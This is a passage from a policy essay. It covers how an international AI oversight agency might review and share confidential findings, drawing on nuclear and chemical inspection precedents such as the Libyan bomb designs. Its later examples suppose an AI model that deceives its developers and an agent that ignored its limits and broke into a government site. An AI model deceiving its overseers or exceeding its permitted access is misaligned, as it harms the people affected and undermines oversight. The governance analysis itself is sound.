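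International inspectors work under strict confidentiality rules. An IAEA safeguards text in a collection from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) forbids staff to disclose confidential information to anyone except the director general and authorised colleagues. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The organisation gives a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities there. Inspectors can read the most sensitive papers at the plant and leave them locked up there.

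Such rules do not always convince the country under inspection. In a 2021 letter on the IAEA's website, Iran complained of two decades of leaks or unauthorised access. In September 2026 it said that breaches of confidentiality had helped people sabotage nuclear sites under IAEA monitoring, according to *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026) from IRNA, Iran's state news agency. Iran has its own reasons for discrediting the inspectors, but suspicion of leaks alone may lead a laboratory to submit as little as possible.

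Governments have also misused inspections. In 1999 news organisations reported that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The UN replaced the inspection body with one that hired its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments. An AI agency would find it difficult to hire its own experts, since most people who understand the newest training methods work for the companies it would review.

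### The bomb designs found in Libya

In December 2003 Libya agreed to give up its secret nuclear weapons programme. It had drawings and instructions for a bomb from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. The IAEA needed to know what was in these documents to check whether Libya could have built the bomb. But its staff came from many countries, most of which had no nuclear weapons and had promised not to acquire them.

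The IAEA put the drawings under seal, its spokesman told CBS News at the time. Member states then agreed to let two inspectors from two nuclear weapon states, both with suitable security clearances, carry out the weapons part of the inspection. Kelley (2023), who took part in the work, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the inspectors studied the designs and used what they learned to look for the means to build the bomb. American officials flew the papers to the United States in January 2004. These arrangements let the agency investigate the Libyan programme without spreading the design among its staff.

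The papers also revealed where the design came from. Some were in Chinese, and investigators concluded that China had passed the design to Pakistan in the early 1980s, before the network sold it to Libya (HeraldNet, 2004). Removing the bomb's measurements would not have hidden the design's origin. Similarly, an AI document may identify a laboratory through its file names, programming habits or choice of tests, so reviewers have to check more than the technical content.

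The arrangement worked partly because both inspectors came from countries that already knew how to build nuclear weapons. By contrast, an American AI reviewer who read a Chinese laboratory's best training method might learn something that no American company knew, and could not forget it afterwards. Sealing one set of papers also did not secure every copy, since Swiss investigators later found nuclear weapon designs on computers belonging to members of the same network. Kelley concludes from the inspections in Libya, Iraq and South Africa that the security culture needs to rise to the standard of classified work.

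### Three ways to guard the information

The agency could do the reviews itself, dividing the work so that each reviewer sees only a few items. It could leave the reviews to officials in the country where the finding was made. Or it could use a joint panel with members from rival countries.

| Arrangement | Who reads the full item | Main danger of a leak | Main danger of too much secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
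| One agency with internal walls | A few of its own staff | One break-in or disloyal employee could expose several countries' secrets | Staff may be too afraid of a leak to release much |
| National reviewers | Officials of the source country | Officials may miss a clue to what they removed | Nobody outside can see what they left out |
| Joint panel | Experts from the source country and its rivals | Members can remember what they read and tell their governments | The source country may refuse to submit its most important findings |

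National review is the safest way to protect a secret, because the full document never leaves the country. Governments already control what international inspectors see. Under US rules published by FindLaw (2025), an IAEA representative can see certain classified information only after the NRC has authorised it in writing. But national officials also have the strongest motive to hide a finding that embarrasses their own companies.

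Internal limits on sharing information would help a central agency only if its computer systems and staff enforced them. Recruiting reviewers from countries without leading AI companies might reduce the conflict of interest, but those reviewers could still take jobs with a developer later. They would also need to know enough to judge the newest methods.

A combination would probably work best. National reviewers could prepare the sanitised version, and the central agency could store only that version and the reasons for each deletion. If another member challenged a deletion, a small joint panel could read the original in a guarded room in the source country, without taking notes or copies. The panel would see few secrets, and a thief who broke into the central agency would find mostly material that other countries had already received. The source country could still refuse to show the original,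 but the panel could report the refusal, so other members would at least know that something was missing.

### Too much secrecy and false safety claims

Officials may lose their jobs for releasing something harmful but seldom face any consequence for withholding a useful warning. In 2004 a senior Pentagon security official told Congress that perhaps half of the information the US government classified did not need to be classified. An American panel that hears appeals over classified documents has released at least part of the text in most of the documents it has ruled on. Its decisions show that a second group of cleared officials often disagrees with the first, though not that most classification is wrong, since people presumably appeal when they expect to win.

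Expiry dates and appeals would correct some of these decisions. The agency could also have a separate team reconsider a random sample of withheld items each year and publish how often that team would have released more. If a withheld finding might have prevented an accident, investigators should examine the decision to withhold it as well as the accident. OPCW rules forbid states from using confidentiality to conceal violations of the treaty, and an AI agency could forbid developers from using it to conceal serious faults.

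Laboratories may also present capability work as safety work if safety work faces fewer controls. A company might describe a method that helps agents complete longer tasks as a way to make them more reliable, and report only the tests on which reliability improved. The best protection is for the agency to judge work by test results rather than by its label. The agency would choose the tests itself, include tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking, and occasionally check work that had skipped review. A laboratory that repeatedly mislabelled its findings could lose the right to skip review.

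Honest mistakes would be harder to catch. A reviewer in 2017 could reasonably have approved reinforcement learning from human feedback as safety research. A stricter reviewer might have withheld it as a possible capability advance, delaying a technique that later made models easier to control. No test can predict every use of a method, so the agency should review approved techniques again before it shares improved versions.

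### Three items under review

The procedure would treat a training method, a set of biology questions and an incident report very differently. The dates below count from submission for the method and the questions, and from discovery for the incident.

| Item | What the agency releases | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method that reduces deception | The cause of the fault and a test for it, without sensitive prompts | All developers of similar models, including the rival's | Within 14 days |
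| | A general warning | The public | After 30 days |
| | The training change | The rival's laboratory, if its own attempts have failed and the tests favour sharing | After 90 days |
| Biology test set | The testing procedure and harmless sample questions | The public | Within 14 days |
| | The full questions, without copies leaving the building | Approved testers in governments that the source country accepts | After 30 days |
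| | Whether a model has crossed the danger threshold | Member governments | After each test |
| Agent's breach of a government site | How to recognise and stop the agent, and what it reached | The government that runs the site | Within 24 hours |
| | Signs of the agent and the type of flaw it used | Other governments and operators at risk | Within 3 days |
| | The cause of the agent's behaviour | All developers of similar agents | After 30 days |
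| | A sanitised report | The public | When the flaw is fixed, or after 90 days with details of any remaining flaw removed |

The training method from the deceptive model example adds capability because it improves the model's work on long tasks, and its existence reveals that the laboratory has agents that do such work. The rival may well find another fix once it has the test. But if it can't, it will spend each month of waiting training models that may deceive their developers. The 90-day period gives the rival time to look for its own fix and the agency time to measure the gain in capability.

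At the end of that period, the rival would have to show that its attempts had failed. It could exaggerate its difficulties to get the method, so the agency should ask for test results from before and after each attempt. If the method also made military agents much more dependable, the reviewers might still refuse to share it. They would have to record that decision and reconsider it within another 90 days.

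The biology questions stay secret for longer because a determined group could learn from them and a developer could train a model on them. Guest and Williams think it is riskier to tell a rival how to test for offensive abilities, such as making bioweapons, than how to test whether a model could evade human oversight. They add that a country may not want its rivals to know how dangerous their own models are, because without that knowledge the rivals might find the models harder to use in a planned attack. But they accept that sharing might be worthwhile if a rival seemed likely enough to cause an accident and unlikely enough to use such abilities. Secrecy is also harder to justify when the main fear is terrorism, because a Chinese company that cannot test its model for biological risks may release the weights to everyone, including people neither government wants to help.

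Under the schedule, a rival government would get the procedure but might never get the questions. Its own virologists could write questions of comparable difficulty, and the two governments could then compare how they chose their experts, marked the answers and set the threshold. The agency would not declassify the questions automatically, but it could release individual ones that experts no longer considered dangerous.

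Withholding the warning about the breach would do immediate harm, so the warning should not wait for an ordinary review. The developer would send the standard form directly to the victim and the agency at the same time. Under this schedule, the Australian government would have heard about the breach of its Medicare portal within a day of OpenAI discovering it.

Other developers would later learn why the agent had ignored its limits, but they would not receive the victim's passwords, the model's unreleased test scores or the exact steps of an attack that still worked. The government that ran the site could ask the agency to leave out its name and the layout of its systems, but could not stop the agency from telling developers how the agent had behaved, since an agent with the same fault might break into another government's site. The full log would stay with the developer, which would have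 to preserve it for a joint panel in case the victim disputed the developer's account.
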